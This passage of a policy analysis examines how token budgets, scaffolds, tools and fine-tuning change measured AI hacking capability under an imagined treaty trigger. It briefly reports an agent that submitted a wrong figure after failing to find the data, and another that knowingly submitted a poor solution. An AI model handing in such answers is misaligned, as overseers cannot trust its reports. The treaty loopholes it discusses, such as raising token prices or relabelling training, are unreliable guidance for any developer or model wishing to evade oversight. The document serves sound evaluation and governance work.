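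Results were less uniform on more complex tests. In a study that used simulated networks and budgets of up to 100 million tokens, AISI found no general plateau and judged that performance would probably keep improving with larger budgets. When McFadyen and colleagues examined five models on The Last Ones, three were still improving at 100 million tokens. The other two had levelled off, the oldest at a low score and the newest, Claude Mythos Preview, after completing most of the attack.

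### The eight-hour trigger at two budgets

AISI's horizons use the same 80% success rate as the treaty, so they can be compared with its eight-hour trigger. Suppose the submitting party's model has exactly the horizons that AISI estimates for the frontier. If the authorised body tests the model with 2.5 million tokens per task, the measured horizon is two hours and the body finds the trigger "not met". With 50 million tokens per task, the same model's horizon is 14 hours and the finding is "met".

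A simple calculation estimates where the answer changes. Let B be the budget in millions of tokens and H the time horizon in hours, and assume a power law:

H = 2 × (B / 2.5)^a

The horizon grows sevenfold while the budget grows twentyfold, so a = ln 7 / ln 20, or about 0.65. Setting H to eight hours gives B = 2.5 × 4^(1/0.65), which is about 21 million tokens.

Two points aren't enough to show that the curve is a power law, though. If each tenfold increase in tokens instead added a fixed number of hours, that number would be about 9.2 given the same points, and the curve would reach eight hours at about 11 million tokens. A body that tested at 15 million tokens could then find the trigger met under this assumption but not under the power law.

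| Budget per attempt | 80% time horizon | Basis | Eight-hour trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million tokens | about 2 hours | AISI's estimate | Not met |
| 11 to 21 million | 8 hours | Calculated between the two estimates | Crossed |
| 50 million | about 14 hours | AISI's estimate | Met |
| 500 million | 23 to 62 hours | Calculated beyond the estimates | Unsafe to rely on |

The disagreement is much larger at 500 million tokens, where the power law gives about 62 hours and the other line about 23. The data don't favor either estimate. AISI's longest narrow hacking task takes 12 hours, so even the 14-hour figure exceeds it, and 62 hours is about five times as long. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt with only 2.5 million tokens, so its results can't show how long a task would have to be before it started to fail.

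The extrapolation is also doubtful for a more general reason. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, by Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, found that the smooth rise in average scores comes from separate tasks, each of which a model tends to solve within a fairly narrow range of token budgets. As the budget grows, the model can solve more tasks, so the average can keep rising smoothly until no such tasks are left. The researchers also found it hard to predict which new tasks a new model would solve.

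A weaker model may miss a trigger at the tested budget but meet it at a larger one. AISI mentions one recent model whose time horizon rose from about 40 minutes at 2.5 million tokens to about four hours at 50 million, short of the eight-hour trigger at both budgets. If its power law continued, it would reach eight hours at about 160 million tokens, which testers could check with the existing tasks. A finding of "not met" at 50 million tokens would be correct for that budget but might be wrong for a user willing to use about three times as many.

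The budget also affects when a halt begins. In February 2026 AISI estimated that horizons measured with 2.5 million tokens were doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate they would take more than nine months to go from two hours to eight, and developers could keep training all that time even though their models already met the trigger at 50 million tokens. The delay might be shorter, since the newest models at the time were improving faster than the estimate.

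### Whether anyone would spend that much

The average run in AISI's tests at the limit of 50 million tokens cost around $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60. These sums are modest, so cost is a weak reason for a delegation opposed to a halt to argue that nobody will spend that many tokens on one task. A security tester paid $100 an hour would charge $800 for an eight-hour job. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model broke into Zero Energy, a hardened network, in every run. Zero Energy is a much harder test, but the fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes and still cost only about $50.

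At AISI's highest price of $60 for a run of 50 million tokens, the ten engineers' $10,000 would buy more than 160 runs, or over 8 billion tokens for a single task. Hardly anyone tests at that scale. On MirrorCode, where models rebuild existing programs from scratch, one model used up to 1 billion tokens and made progress that earlier models could not. AISI says the work would take an engineer weeks.

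Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates spending more because the work is longer from spending more relative to what a person would charge for the same work. A budget is extravagant only if it is high relative to what a person would charge, and the $10 runs are far from that.

The objection is stronger where extra tokens have stopped helping. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) found that returns diminished and scores eventually plateaued in every release period he examined. His data came mostly from exam-style benchmarks in mathematics and science, where there is less to explore than on a network. On most of these benchmarks, the budget at which scores peaked had grown over time.

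AISI and Irregular also looked for the budget with the lowest cost per success, meaning the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. As the budget grows, this cost falls at first because longer attempts begin to work, then rises because more money goes into attempts that still fail. A criminal who wants value for money would choose the budget with the lowest cost per success, but the model may be able to do more with a larger one. If $10 attempts succeed 30% of the time and $20 attempts succeed 40% of the time, each success costs about $33 with the smaller budget and $50 with the larger one. An intelligence agency that badly wanted access would still choose the larger budget.

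Computing budgets that look extravagant today may soon be ordinary. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a broad index of AI benchmarks falls by a median factor of 73 a year, and cites estimates from the research group Epoch that range from 9 to 900. At a factor of 73, a score that costs $1 million to reach now would cost $10,000 in about 13 months, while at a factor of 9 the same drop would take a little over two years.

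Much of that fall comes from switching to newer models. In *OpenRUA* (2026), a study of AI agents controlling robots, the cost of each success fell from $93.30 with Anthropic's Sonnet 5 to $11.20 with Fable 5.1. Fable charged more per token, but each success cost less because it succeeded more often and in fewer steps. For a treaty body, falling costs are therefore a better guide to when a capability will become affordable than to the future price of running a particular model. A halt might slow the fall by delaying newer models.

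### Putting the budget into the trigger

An eight-hour trigger is incomplete without a stated computing budget, because the same model can meet it with one budget and miss it with another. Published tests often leave the budget out. McFadyen and colleagues surveyed 61 sources that reported benchmark results and found that 42 gave no token limit.

The ten-engineer clause allows $10,000 of computing per task but doesn't specify how many attempts count or whether the model is told which ones failed. If the treaty counts dollars at list prices, a developer could also reduce the number of tokens testers may use by raising the price of its own model. A limit in tokens would avoid this, but tokens from a large model cost more to produce than tokens from a small one, and newer models can often do more with the same number. Negotiators could set the limit in dollars and have the authorised body convert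 it into tokens before testing begins, using the cost of the hardware.

Testers may not have to spend the whole allowance. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking when extra tokens stop helping models solve harder tasks. Jorgensen and colleagues could tell successive generations of models apart with 20 runs of at most 1 million tokens, whereas the full evaluation took five runs on each of 107 tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per run. But telling two models apart is easier than measuring the most either can do. If the score is below the trigger and still rising when the testers' money runs out, the body must either find more money or estimate the rest of the curve. That estimate is one possible basis for an elicitation margin.

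## What scaffolds, tools and fine-tuning add

A larger token budget lets a model work longer, but the model may still lack a browser, refuse the task or lose track of what it was doing. Testers can fix these problems by changing the scaffold, adding tools or fine-tuning the model.

### What each method repairs

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes the two simple scaffolds used to measure most of METR's time horizons. In ReAct, the model takes an action, sees the result and repeats. In Triframe, one copy of the model suggests a strategy, others propose actions and others rate the proposals. The scaffold carries out only the top-rated action, which helps a model whose first proposal is often bad. Claude Code and Codex, the coding products of Anthropic and OpenAI, prompt the model to keep a to-do list, which helps with long tasks.

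Tools let a model find things out and check its work. A model with a command line can run the program it has just written and read any error messages, and one with a browser can look up facts it never learned. A tool adds little if the model rarely needs it or uses it badly.

Fine-tuning can teach a model to call tools correctly or to persist after a setback. It can also stop a model from refusing requests, or add skill in a subject. To fine-tune a model, the tester needs either its weights or a fine-tuning service that the developer runs.

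### METR's estimate from 2024

In March 2024 METR published a rough estimate of how much scaffolds, tools and fine-tuning add. The estimate used 195 fairly easy tasks in 12 families, such as repairing a faulty server, copying a simple game and answering science questions with a browser. Each attempt could use up to 500,000 tokens, by which point scores had levelled off.

METR first tested different versions of GPT-4 with the same basic scaffold. The model straight from its initial training completed 5% of the tasks, and the June 2023 version, after OpenAI's post-training, completed 30%. That gain was about as large as the difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 with METR's best scaffold.

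METR then kept the June 2023 model and improved the scaffold, adding tools for editing files, browsing and reading images. In the most elaborate version, the model generated eight possible actions at every step, and a second copy, fine-tuned on 8,947 human ratings, picked the best. The score rose only to 38%. Both figures had an uncertainty of six points either side, so the gain was not statistically significant.

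METR gave reasons why its estimates of these gains might be too high. It had chosen tasks whose difficulty was likely to separate the agents, and it kept some task families only after an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo had succeeded at part of them. It had also spent only a day or two on prompting the raw model, and more work would probably have raised the 5%.

Other reasons suggest the opposite. The tasks did not focus on dangerous capabilities. OpenAI may have trained the model less for these, which would leave more room for improvement. METR also skipped some obvious techniques, such as fine-tuning the model on human demonstrations. It could fine-tune only through OpenAI's API, the service outsiders use to run a model, which offered only one type of training.

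The study is old, but it shows that a treaty body's result can depend heavily on when it tests. A body that tested GPT-4 before its post-training could have recorded 5% for a model that later scored 30% with the same scaffold. A careless choice of scaffold could also have lowered the result. Two open-source scaffolds that METR tried, including a different version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's own basic scaffold.

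### One model under several scaffolds

In more recent comparisons, the difference in score ranges from almost nothing to a near doubling. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used CORE-Bench v1.1, whose 39 tasks require an agent to get a published paper's code running and report its results. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) ran three open-weight models on 642 repaired programming tasks. *OfficePrism* (2026) tested ten models on business operations under five scaffolds. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) collects published results, including one from the original SWE-Bench Pro.

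| Test | Model | Lowest score | Highest score | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench v1.1 | GPT-5.4 | 51.3% (CORE-Agent) | 94.9% (Codex) | 43.6 |
| CORE-Bench v1.1 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.1% (OpenCode) | 100% (CORE-Agent) | 17.9 |
| OfficePrism | Qwen3.6-plus | 53.6% | 69.0% | 15.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.9% (standard scaffold) | 55.4% (Claude Code) | 9.5 |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 | Inkling | 84.1% (Pi) | 91.6% (OpenCode) | 7.5 |
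| SWE-Bench Pro V2 | Kimi K3 | 96.0% (Pi) | 97.7% (OpenCode) | 1.7 |

The Qwen result was the largest difference in OfficePrism, where the median was 8.6 points. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) found a median range of 15.6 points for the same model under different scaffolds on the public leaderboard of SWE-bench, an older programming test. Part of that is noise or unrecorded change, since repeat entries of the same model and scaffold differed by a median of 5.4 points. The 16-point gap in the imagined treaty test is therefore realistic. But all these ranges compare the best scaffold with the worst, and a body that started with an average one would miss less of a model's capability.

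The small differences between scaffolds on SWE-Bench Pro V2 may understate the scaffold's effect, because models that solve 96% of the tasks have little room to improve. On the 51 hardest tasks, Inkling solved 21 with one scaffold and 32 with another, a difference of about 22 percentage points. The scores of Kimi K3 and the third model, GLM-5.3, still hardly varied. The scaffold made more difference to token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task under Pi and 2.6 million under mini-swe-agent, so a tight token budget could have given it a low score under mini-swe-agent.

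One task illustrates why GPT-5.4 did poorly with CORE-Agent. The links to the data pointed to a folder that didn't exist. GPT-5.4 searched the web for the paper's published results and submitted a figure from the wrong experiment. Claude Opus 4.6 met a similar fault under the same scaffold, repaired the links and got the right answer. Under Codex, GPT-5.4 ran the paper's code, traced a crash to its cause and fixed it.

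Nadgir and colleagues found the same pattern across their tests. Agents that made a targeted repair to the original code succeeded 95% of the time, while those that rewrote it from scratch succeeded 68%. Agents using Codex made targeted repairs in 82% of cases, compared with only 49% for those using CORE-Agent. GPT-5.4 was evidently able to do most of this work, but a test with CORE-Agent alone would not have shown this.

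Stronger models may be less sensitive to the scaffold. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that scaffolds have a larger effect on weaker models. The 2026 survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* gives SWE-bench results of 23% to 39% for GPT-4o and 73% to 78% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, though the second range mixes two models. GPT-5.4 is a clear exception, so a treaty body could not assume that a capable model will do well under any reasonable scaffold.

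Comparisons based on very little data can mislead in either direction. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that changing one setting moved GPT-4o's score on 15 customer-service tasks by 27 points, but noise from single attempts was about 13 points.

### Why more tasks do not solve the problem

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed 22 benchmarks to see whether a ranking of models would survive a change of tasks or scaffolds. Their measure runs from 0 to 1 and, in simplified notation, is:

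reliability = M / (M + T/n + S/k + R/(n × k))

M is the variation in results that comes from lasting differences between models. T comes from particular models suiting particular tasks, S from particular models suiting particular scaffolds, and R is the remainder. The test uses n tasks and k scaffolds. As n grows, the terms containing it shrink towards zero, but S/k stays the same. If S equalled M, the test's reliability could never exceed 0.5 with one scaffold or 0.8 with four.

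When Hardy and colleagues ranked models, reliability ranged from 0.15 to 0.84 across the benchmarks. Even an unlimited supply of similar tasks would have raised it by at most about 0.10. Reliability was at least 0.93 when they ranked fixed pairs of model and scaffold, so a test can rank pairs very consistently while revealing little about the models.

A training trigger is more sensitive to the choice of scaffold than a ranking is. A scaffold that lowers every model's score equally leaves the ranking unchanged, but it can push a model below the treaty's 80% threshold. Averaging scores over several scaffolds would give a steadier figure, but the trigger depends on the score with the best scaffold.

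### Simple scaffolds or commercial products

One objection to METR's use of plain scaffolds is that engineers use models in Claude Code or Codex, which their makers have spent far more effort improving. If the objection is right, METR's time horizons understate the capability users already get.

In February 2026, METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, and found no significant difference from running them in ReAct and Triframe. When it repeatedly resampled the results, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of samples, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. Quadrupling Claude Code's token budget barely changed its time horizon.

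One explanation is that companies design these products for use with a person watching. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes finished by offering further help to a user who wasn't there. Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code made a four-step plan, found at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway.

The CORE-Bench team found the opposite with the same Claude model. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that Opus 4.5 scored 42% with the team's own scaffold, CORE-Agent, and 78% with Claude Code, which rose to 95% after the grading was corrected. Claude Code was also cheaper, at $87 for the whole test compared with more than $150 for CORE-Agent, according to the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *CORE-Bench Hard*. The team suggested that Anthropic may have tuned the newer models to its own product, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions had begun to hinder models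 that no longer needed them.

A product like Claude Code doesn't always produce the higher score. The older Opus 4.1 scored 51% with CORE-Agent and 42% with Claude Code. On the corrected version of the benchmark, Opus 4.5 solved only three more of the 39 tasks with Claude Code than with CORE-Agent, while Opus 4.6 solved three more with CORE-Agent. The corrected benchmark has different tasks, so Opus 4.5's smaller gap has no single clear cause.

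METR's null result has limits too. It covers two models from 2025, and METR's wrappers for the products were still rough. METR thought that a version of GPT-5 trained for Codex might do much better, though it doubted that the time horizon would more than double. But under a treaty with an eight-hour trigger, a doubling from five hours to ten would change the finding.

Evaluators have since moved towards trying both. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR now compares ReAct, Triframe, Claude Code, Codex and others on a small set of practice tasks to choose one before the main test. Epoch AI recommends a standard scaffold for comparing models and leading products for assessing the most that models can do. A capability finding needs the second approach. Evaluators must also keep their methods current. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that the same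 models' scores rose significantly when Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, environments and token limits in February 2026.

Testing a model with even the best single scaffold can understate its capability. On the corrected CORE-Bench, Opus 4.5 scored 82% with both CORE-Agent and OpenCode, but the results differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. Across three scaffolds, it completed every task at least once. Some of that gain comes from having three attempts, but an attacker could also use all three scaffolds.

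### A developer's worst-case test

Published evidence on fine-tuning for dangerous capabilities is scarcer, and one of the fullest studies comes from a developer. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, two models whose weights anyone can download and train further. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to estimate how dangerous a skilled attacker could make the larger one by fine-tuning versions of it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and a computing budget of perhaps a million dollars or more, but who could not build such a model from scratch.

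The researchers compared these versions with existing open models and with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its "High" risk level in both fields. In biology, fine-tuning produced large gains on many tests, partly because the model stopped refusing and partly because it became more skilled. The fine-tuned model still trailed human experts at finding faults in laboratory protocols, and it beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's own tests, by one point.

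Fine-tuning hardly helped with hacking. The score on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and no version got through a simulated network without hints. Other training and scaffolding methods added no more than four points.

The original model had never refused the hacking tests, so fine-tuning had no refusals to remove. The fine-tuned model didn't try to browse in 74% of attempts, and browsing helped it make progress in only 4%. Most of its failures were general ones, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon. OpenAI had already trained it extensively for agent work.

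OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach High in either field. This conclusion is much better supported than it would be if the tests had used the released version, which refused many of the biology questions. But OpenAI chose the methods and judged the results, and it wanted to release the model.

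Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have elicited the model's full capability. Their training sets were small and contained no previously unknown flaws in real software, and their scaffolds were basic. They did not fine-tune the rival open models, so the comparison probably understates what attackers could already do with them. The weak hacking gains were measured on one model from 2025, and newer models that can break through hardened networks might respond differently to training.

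### Which gains are large

The largest gains come from removing an obstacle. Before post-training, GPT-4 had not learned to work as an agent, and the CORE-Agent scaffold led GPT-5.4 into bad workarounds. The biology version of gpt-oss gained partly because it stopped refusing. In each case the model already had much of the ability, or could acquire it with moderate training.

Once a model is well trained for a type of work and has a scaffold that suits it, further changes tend to add much less. The scores of two of the three models on SWE-Bench Pro V2 varied by less than two points, and extra hacking practice improved gpt-oss only a little. Developers have trained their models heavily for programming, so small gains are most likely on programming tests. METR's caution from 2024 still applies to dangerous capabilities that developers have not tried to improve.

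The answer also depends on what limits the model in each domain. Many biology tests measure knowledge, so a browser can help as long as the model is willing to answer. Hacking depends more on carrying out a long series of steps, where the right tools also matter. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* lists the Institute's finding that better scaffolds consistently raise hacking scores by improving access to tools. OpenAI's weaker result for browsing doesn't contradict this, because a browser is only one tool and OpenAI's model seldom used it. For the imagined hacking trigger, it therefore seems better for testers to try several scaffolds before fine-tuning, though neither can replace the other.

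### What an outside evaluator cannot try

Most outside evaluators reach a closed model only through an API. They can change the prompts, scaffold and tools, but they depend on the developer for everything else. The choice of API can also affect the score. Epoch AI notes that the developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on a customer-service test between its own API and a standard alternative.

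Developers can give evaluators fairly generous access of this kind. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI gave it the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning and a guide to setting up Codex. The guide should make a badly matched scaffold less likely, and a version with fewer restrictions should reduce refusals.

API access still rules out some of the strongest methods. Unless the developer offers a suitable service, an evaluator without the weights cannot:

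- reward the model for success on the evaluator's own tasks, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss
- put back knowledge that the developer filtered out of the training data, which Wallace and colleagues thought might add further gains
- alter the model's internal numbers directly, or test an earlier version that the developer has not made available.

Someone who stole the weights could attempt the first two with enough money and skill, and could also alter the model directly. The weights alone would not let an evaluator match a developer, since OpenAI's study also relied on the company's own training software, data and computing power. An evaluator limited to an API must either leave these methods untested or rely on the developer's account of them.

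## Improvements made after a finding

Even an evaluator with the weights, the best scaffold and ample computing power can only measure a model with the methods available at the time. People keep learning how to get more out of a model after its training ends, so a finding can be correct when the authorised body issues it and wrong a year later.

Suppose testers try everything that the ten-engineer clause allows, and the model's best score on the treaty's tasks is 74%. The trigger is 80%, so "not met" is the right finding. Four later developments could take the same model past 80% with no new large training run:

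- A better scaffold might stop the model from losing track of long attacks.
- A new tool might handle a step that the model used to get wrong.
- Tokens might become cheaper. If the model's score rises by 20 points for each tenfold increase in tokens, it needs 10^(6/20), or about twice as many, to gain the missing six points. The clause's $10,000 will buy them once the cost of running the model halves.
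- The developer might carry out more post-training, for example by rewarding the model for successful break-ins.

### Compute-equivalent gain

These improvements are hard to compare, because six points on a hacking test and six points on a maths test may represent very different amounts of progress. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit. The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which training computing would have to grow to improve a model as much as the enhancement does. If a model trained with computing C reaches some score with the enhancement, and a plain model would need computing C′ to reach the same score, then:

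compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

A gain of 5 means that the enhanced model performs like a plain one trained with five times the computing.

Davidson and colleagues searched published papers, rather than running their own experiments, for cases in which a small model with an enhancement beat a larger model without it. In one case, a model with 6 billion parameters wrote 100 solutions to each maths problem, and a second model, fine-tuned to judge them, picked the best. This beat a model with 175 billion parameters that had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the enhancement was equivalent to at least a 26-fold increase in training compute.

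| Enhancement | What it beat | Gain | One-time cost, as a share of original training | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools (Toolformer) | A model trained with 20 times the computing, on facts, maths and dates | over 20 | about 0.1% | unchanged |
| Prompting to reason step by step | Growth from 62 to 540 billion parameters, on two maths tests | about 9 | none | 10 times |
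| Picking the best of 100 solutions | A model with 175 billion parameters, on maths problems | over 26 | about 0.05% | 200 times |
| A scaffold that searches through possible actions (LATS) | GPT-4 with simple prompting, on programming | over 10 | none | about 80 times |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | A model with 540 billion parameters, on two hard tests | over 67 | about 10% | unchanged |

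Most of the enhancements in the survey had a gain above 5, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. But the individual figures are rough. Researchers tend to publish results on the tests where their method does best, and Toolformer had roughly no gain on translation. The largest model in the step-by-step comparison was also undertrained for its size, which made the enhancement look better. When Davidson and colleagues used data from newer models, they found much smaller gains. A simple extrapolation gave a gain of 1.2 million for one combination of methods on a maths test, and they thought some of these extrapolated figures were implausibly high.

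The measure also fails where a treaty on hacking would need it most. A model with only a text box cannot attack a network, however much computing went into its training, so there is no C′ to compare. Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing one scaffold with another instead. Training experiments can give cleaner figures for other kinds of progress. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes training a small version of GPT-2 with improved algorithms, then calculating how much more computing the model would have needed without them.

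### A forecast of tenfold gains each year

In 2024 Lifland, Becker and Campos, in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, tried to turn such estimates into a trend. They wanted to know how much more a released or stolen model could do as enhancements accumulated, which is also what a treaty body would want to know about an old finding. They adjusted each gain, largely by judgement, to suit an imaginary "average task". They then grouped the enhancements into five categories and combined the category totals so that each smaller one counted for less:

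total gain = C₀ × C₁^0.6 × C₂^0.36 × C₃^0.216 × C₄^0.13

By October 2023 the totals were 169 for better fine-tuning data, 161 for choosing among solutions, 45 for prompting, 44 for scaffolds and 16 for tools. The formula combines these into a gain of about 45,000. A trend line through the estimates since 2020 rose about tenfold a year.

The exponent of 0.6 was a guess about how well enhancements combine. Other values that the forecasters thought defensible gave estimates from fourfold to fortyfold a year. They warned readers not to take the number too seriously, and pointed out that part of the gain came from using more computing at run time. They also expected diminishing returns, and perhaps a ceiling, for any one model. They thought no enhancement would make GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming. They recommended that future work forecast test scores directly.

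*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) is the closest thing to a later test, though an indirect one. Zhang, Jin and colleagues analysed thousands of open models on six benchmarks. For each amount of initial training computing, they estimated a boundary score that only the top 2% of post-trained models exceed. If post-training were adding the equivalent of ten times the computing every year on every task, this boundary should have risen quickly, but on four of the six benchmarks it hardly moved between successive periods. The boundaries fitted to older models also held for a further 2,400 models released up to March 2026, with the main exceptions in advanced maths.

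In maths the boundary kept rising, mostly for models with a lot of initial training. The estimated best score for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% over the period covered by the data, though this compares different models rather than tracking one model as it improved. Zhang and colleagues also ran every model through one standard testing process, so their results provide little evidence about better scaffolds. Still, the results are evidence against applying a single annual rate to every capability. A treaty body would need a forecast specific to hacking, which neither study provides.

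### What keeps improving during a halt

A finding of "met" stops large training runs, but the engineers who were preparing the next run can start improving scaffolds for existing models. They would have plenty of help from AI. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's production software as of May 2026.

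Models can also build scaffolds that raise other models' scores. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) tested this on reasoning about other people's beliefs, and the strongest builders achieved the largest gains. Between them, the best scaffolds corrected 97% of the original errors. Much of the difference came from code that exploited regularities in the test, so the result may not carry over to hacking a real network.

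Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues argue that changes to a model's scaffold can extend what it can do, though with fixed weights it will eventually reach a limit. For example, an agent stuck on an unreliable software test might write a small program to isolate the fault, then use it to check repairs it could not have checked before. To find out how far such gains can go, they propose keeping one model fixed, adding tools one at a time and counting how many tasks it can ever solve. They have not run the experiment, so the limit is unknown.

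There are reasons to expect slower progress during a halt than before it. Davidson and colleagues note that larger models often benefit more from enhancements, and a halt would stop larger models from being developed. In METR's 2024 study, a good deal of scaffolding work added only eight points to GPT-4's score, though the model in the example above needs only six.

A treaty could hardly ban work on scaffolds, which are ordinary software that a student can write at home, but it could require the authorised body to keep testing existing models throughout a halt. If testing stopped along with training, nobody would know how far capability had risen by the time the parties discussed whether to resume training.

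### Whether post-training counts as training

If an agreement halts "training" without defining it, the parties could dispute whether the halt covers post-training. Post-training raised GPT-4's score about three times as much as METR's scaffolding did.

If a halt covers post-training, it closes off that source of growth. It also stops developers from training their models to refuse dangerous requests, and hospitals or law firms from adapting a model to their own work. The authorised body would need an exemption, because its testers fine-tune models to elicit their full capability. Developers would ask for an exemption for safety work, and inspectors might struggle to tell whether a safety training run had also made the model better at hacking.

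A strict definition that counts any change to a model's weights as training would also have odd results. Some systems use test-time training, which adjusts the weights while the model is working on a problem, so an ordinary user of such a system could breach the halt. A rewritten scaffold would remain lawful even if it improved the model more, as Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues point out in their criticism of audits that check only whether the weights have changed.

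If post-training does not count, a developer can lawfully keep improving a model throughout the halt. It also has an incentive to describe a very large reinforcement learning run as post-training.

A limit on computing is a compromise between the two, but it needs to be low. Davidson and colleagues put GPT-4's training at roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's cap of 10²³ would allow post-training that uses up to 0.5% as much. Most of the fine-tuning methods in their survey used less than that, including tool use, judging solutions and learning to follow instructions, so the cap would have allowed them for a model of GPT-4's size. A much lower cap would prohibit more methods, but small runs need few chips and are harder for inspectors to detect.

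The best rule is probably to count all post-training of a model towards one running total, so that a developer cannot avoid the cap by splitting a large run into ten small ones. A model whose total passes the cap would need a new finding. This rule would not cover gains from scaffolds and tools, so findings also need an expiry date.

### How long a finding should last

The simplest limit is an expiry date. A finding of "not met" might lapse after six months. If training may continue after that until somebody repeats the test, the submitting party gains by delaying the retest. Requiring training to stop when the finding lapses would give that party good reason to cooperate, though the treaty should allow an extension when the authorised body causes the delay.

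The forecast by Lifland and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much could change in six months. At a tenfold annual rate, the gain would be about 3.2-fold, compared with about 2-fold at their lower rate and 6.3-fold at their higher one. These figures are too uncertain to determine the right period, but they suggest that a finding several years old would be worth little.

Anthropic's policies show how a testing schedule can loosen. According to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, the company's original policy required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute (the computing used in training, adjusted for better algorithms) and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. A later version lengthened the interval to six months. Under that version, Anthropic committed only to check "routinely" whether the six months had passed, which *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*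 criticizes as weaker than a firm deadline. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July. It provides for Risk Reports and includes sections on their timing and on external review.

A treaty could instead require a new test after a gain of a specified size. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues find that developers mostly tie new assessments to training. Google's policy, for example, calls for one after a post-training run. A better scaffold that appears between runs can therefore go untested. OpenAI's April 2025 policy partly addresses this problem. It covers any agent system that substantially advances the frontier, including one that only OpenAI's staff use, though the company decides what counts as substantial.

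The authorised body could apply a more exact rule by keeping a private set of practice tasks and trying each promising new scaffold on them. If the score rose by five points, for example, the rule might require a full test. On fifty tasks, a rise of that size could easily be due to chance, so the body would have to run the old and new scaffolds several times on the same tasks.

Reopening a finding when new evidence appears handles surprises better. A researcher who got the model to 80% within the clause's limits could send the logs to the authorised body, which would try to reproduce the result. This check would also discourage rival states from making frivolous claims. But the people most likely to discover an improvement work for the developer and have strong reasons not to disclose it, so the treaty would have to require developers to report large gains.

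The remaining option is to include a forecast in the original finding. Google already does something similar. Its testers use scaffolds and other aids to "assess the capabilities of systems that will likely be produced with the model", according to its April 2026 policy, as quoted by Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues. In the same month Google added "tracked capability levels", which Google DeepMind (2025), in a post since updated, describes as a way to spot less extreme risks sooner. A treaty could use such a lower level to decide which models to test more often, without halting anything.

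A forecast can prompt action before a capability appears, but a range of fourfold to fortyfold a year is a poor basis for stopping training, whatever margin negotiators derive from it. For a model that stays on the developer's servers, a six-month expiry date, a duty to report gains and a right to reopen the finding seem better. Redwood Research sensibly suggests testing under conditions somewhat more favourable to an attacker than today's, so that small improvements between tests do not matter.

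These rules would have to be firmer than the ones companies write for themselves, and a fixed date is at least easy to enforce. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' policies against 65 criteria, and the best received 34%. Many policies used phrases such as "as appropriate" for important decisions. California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own policy, but Stelling and colleagues note that the law doesn't make clear what counts as a violation.

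### Models that nobody can recall

Expiry dates and repeat tests are useful only if someone can act on the new result. The developer of a closed model can restrict access to it, watch for dangerous use or switch off a risky feature. None of this is possible with an open-weight model such as gpt-oss.

Suppose a developer releases the weights of the model that scored 74%, and eight months later a new scaffold raises its score to 85%. The authorised body can change its finding to "met" and halt further training, but everyone who downloaded the model still has it and can use the new scaffold. Retesting the model would help defenders prepare and might affect the next release, but it could not undo this one. The same problem arises if the weights are stolen.

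A finding made before an open release has to cover what the model could do later, for as long as people are likely to use it. The available forecasts are weak over such periods. Annual gains of fourfold to fortyfold compound to between 16-fold and 1,600-fold after two years.

The authorised body could replace part of the forecast with observation. The developer might first offer the model through an API for a year, with a fine-tuning service, while outsiders build scaffolds and tools for it. The body would then test the model with the best of these before allowing release of the weights. It would still need to make some allowance for later gains, because attackers with the weights could try things that an API does not permit.

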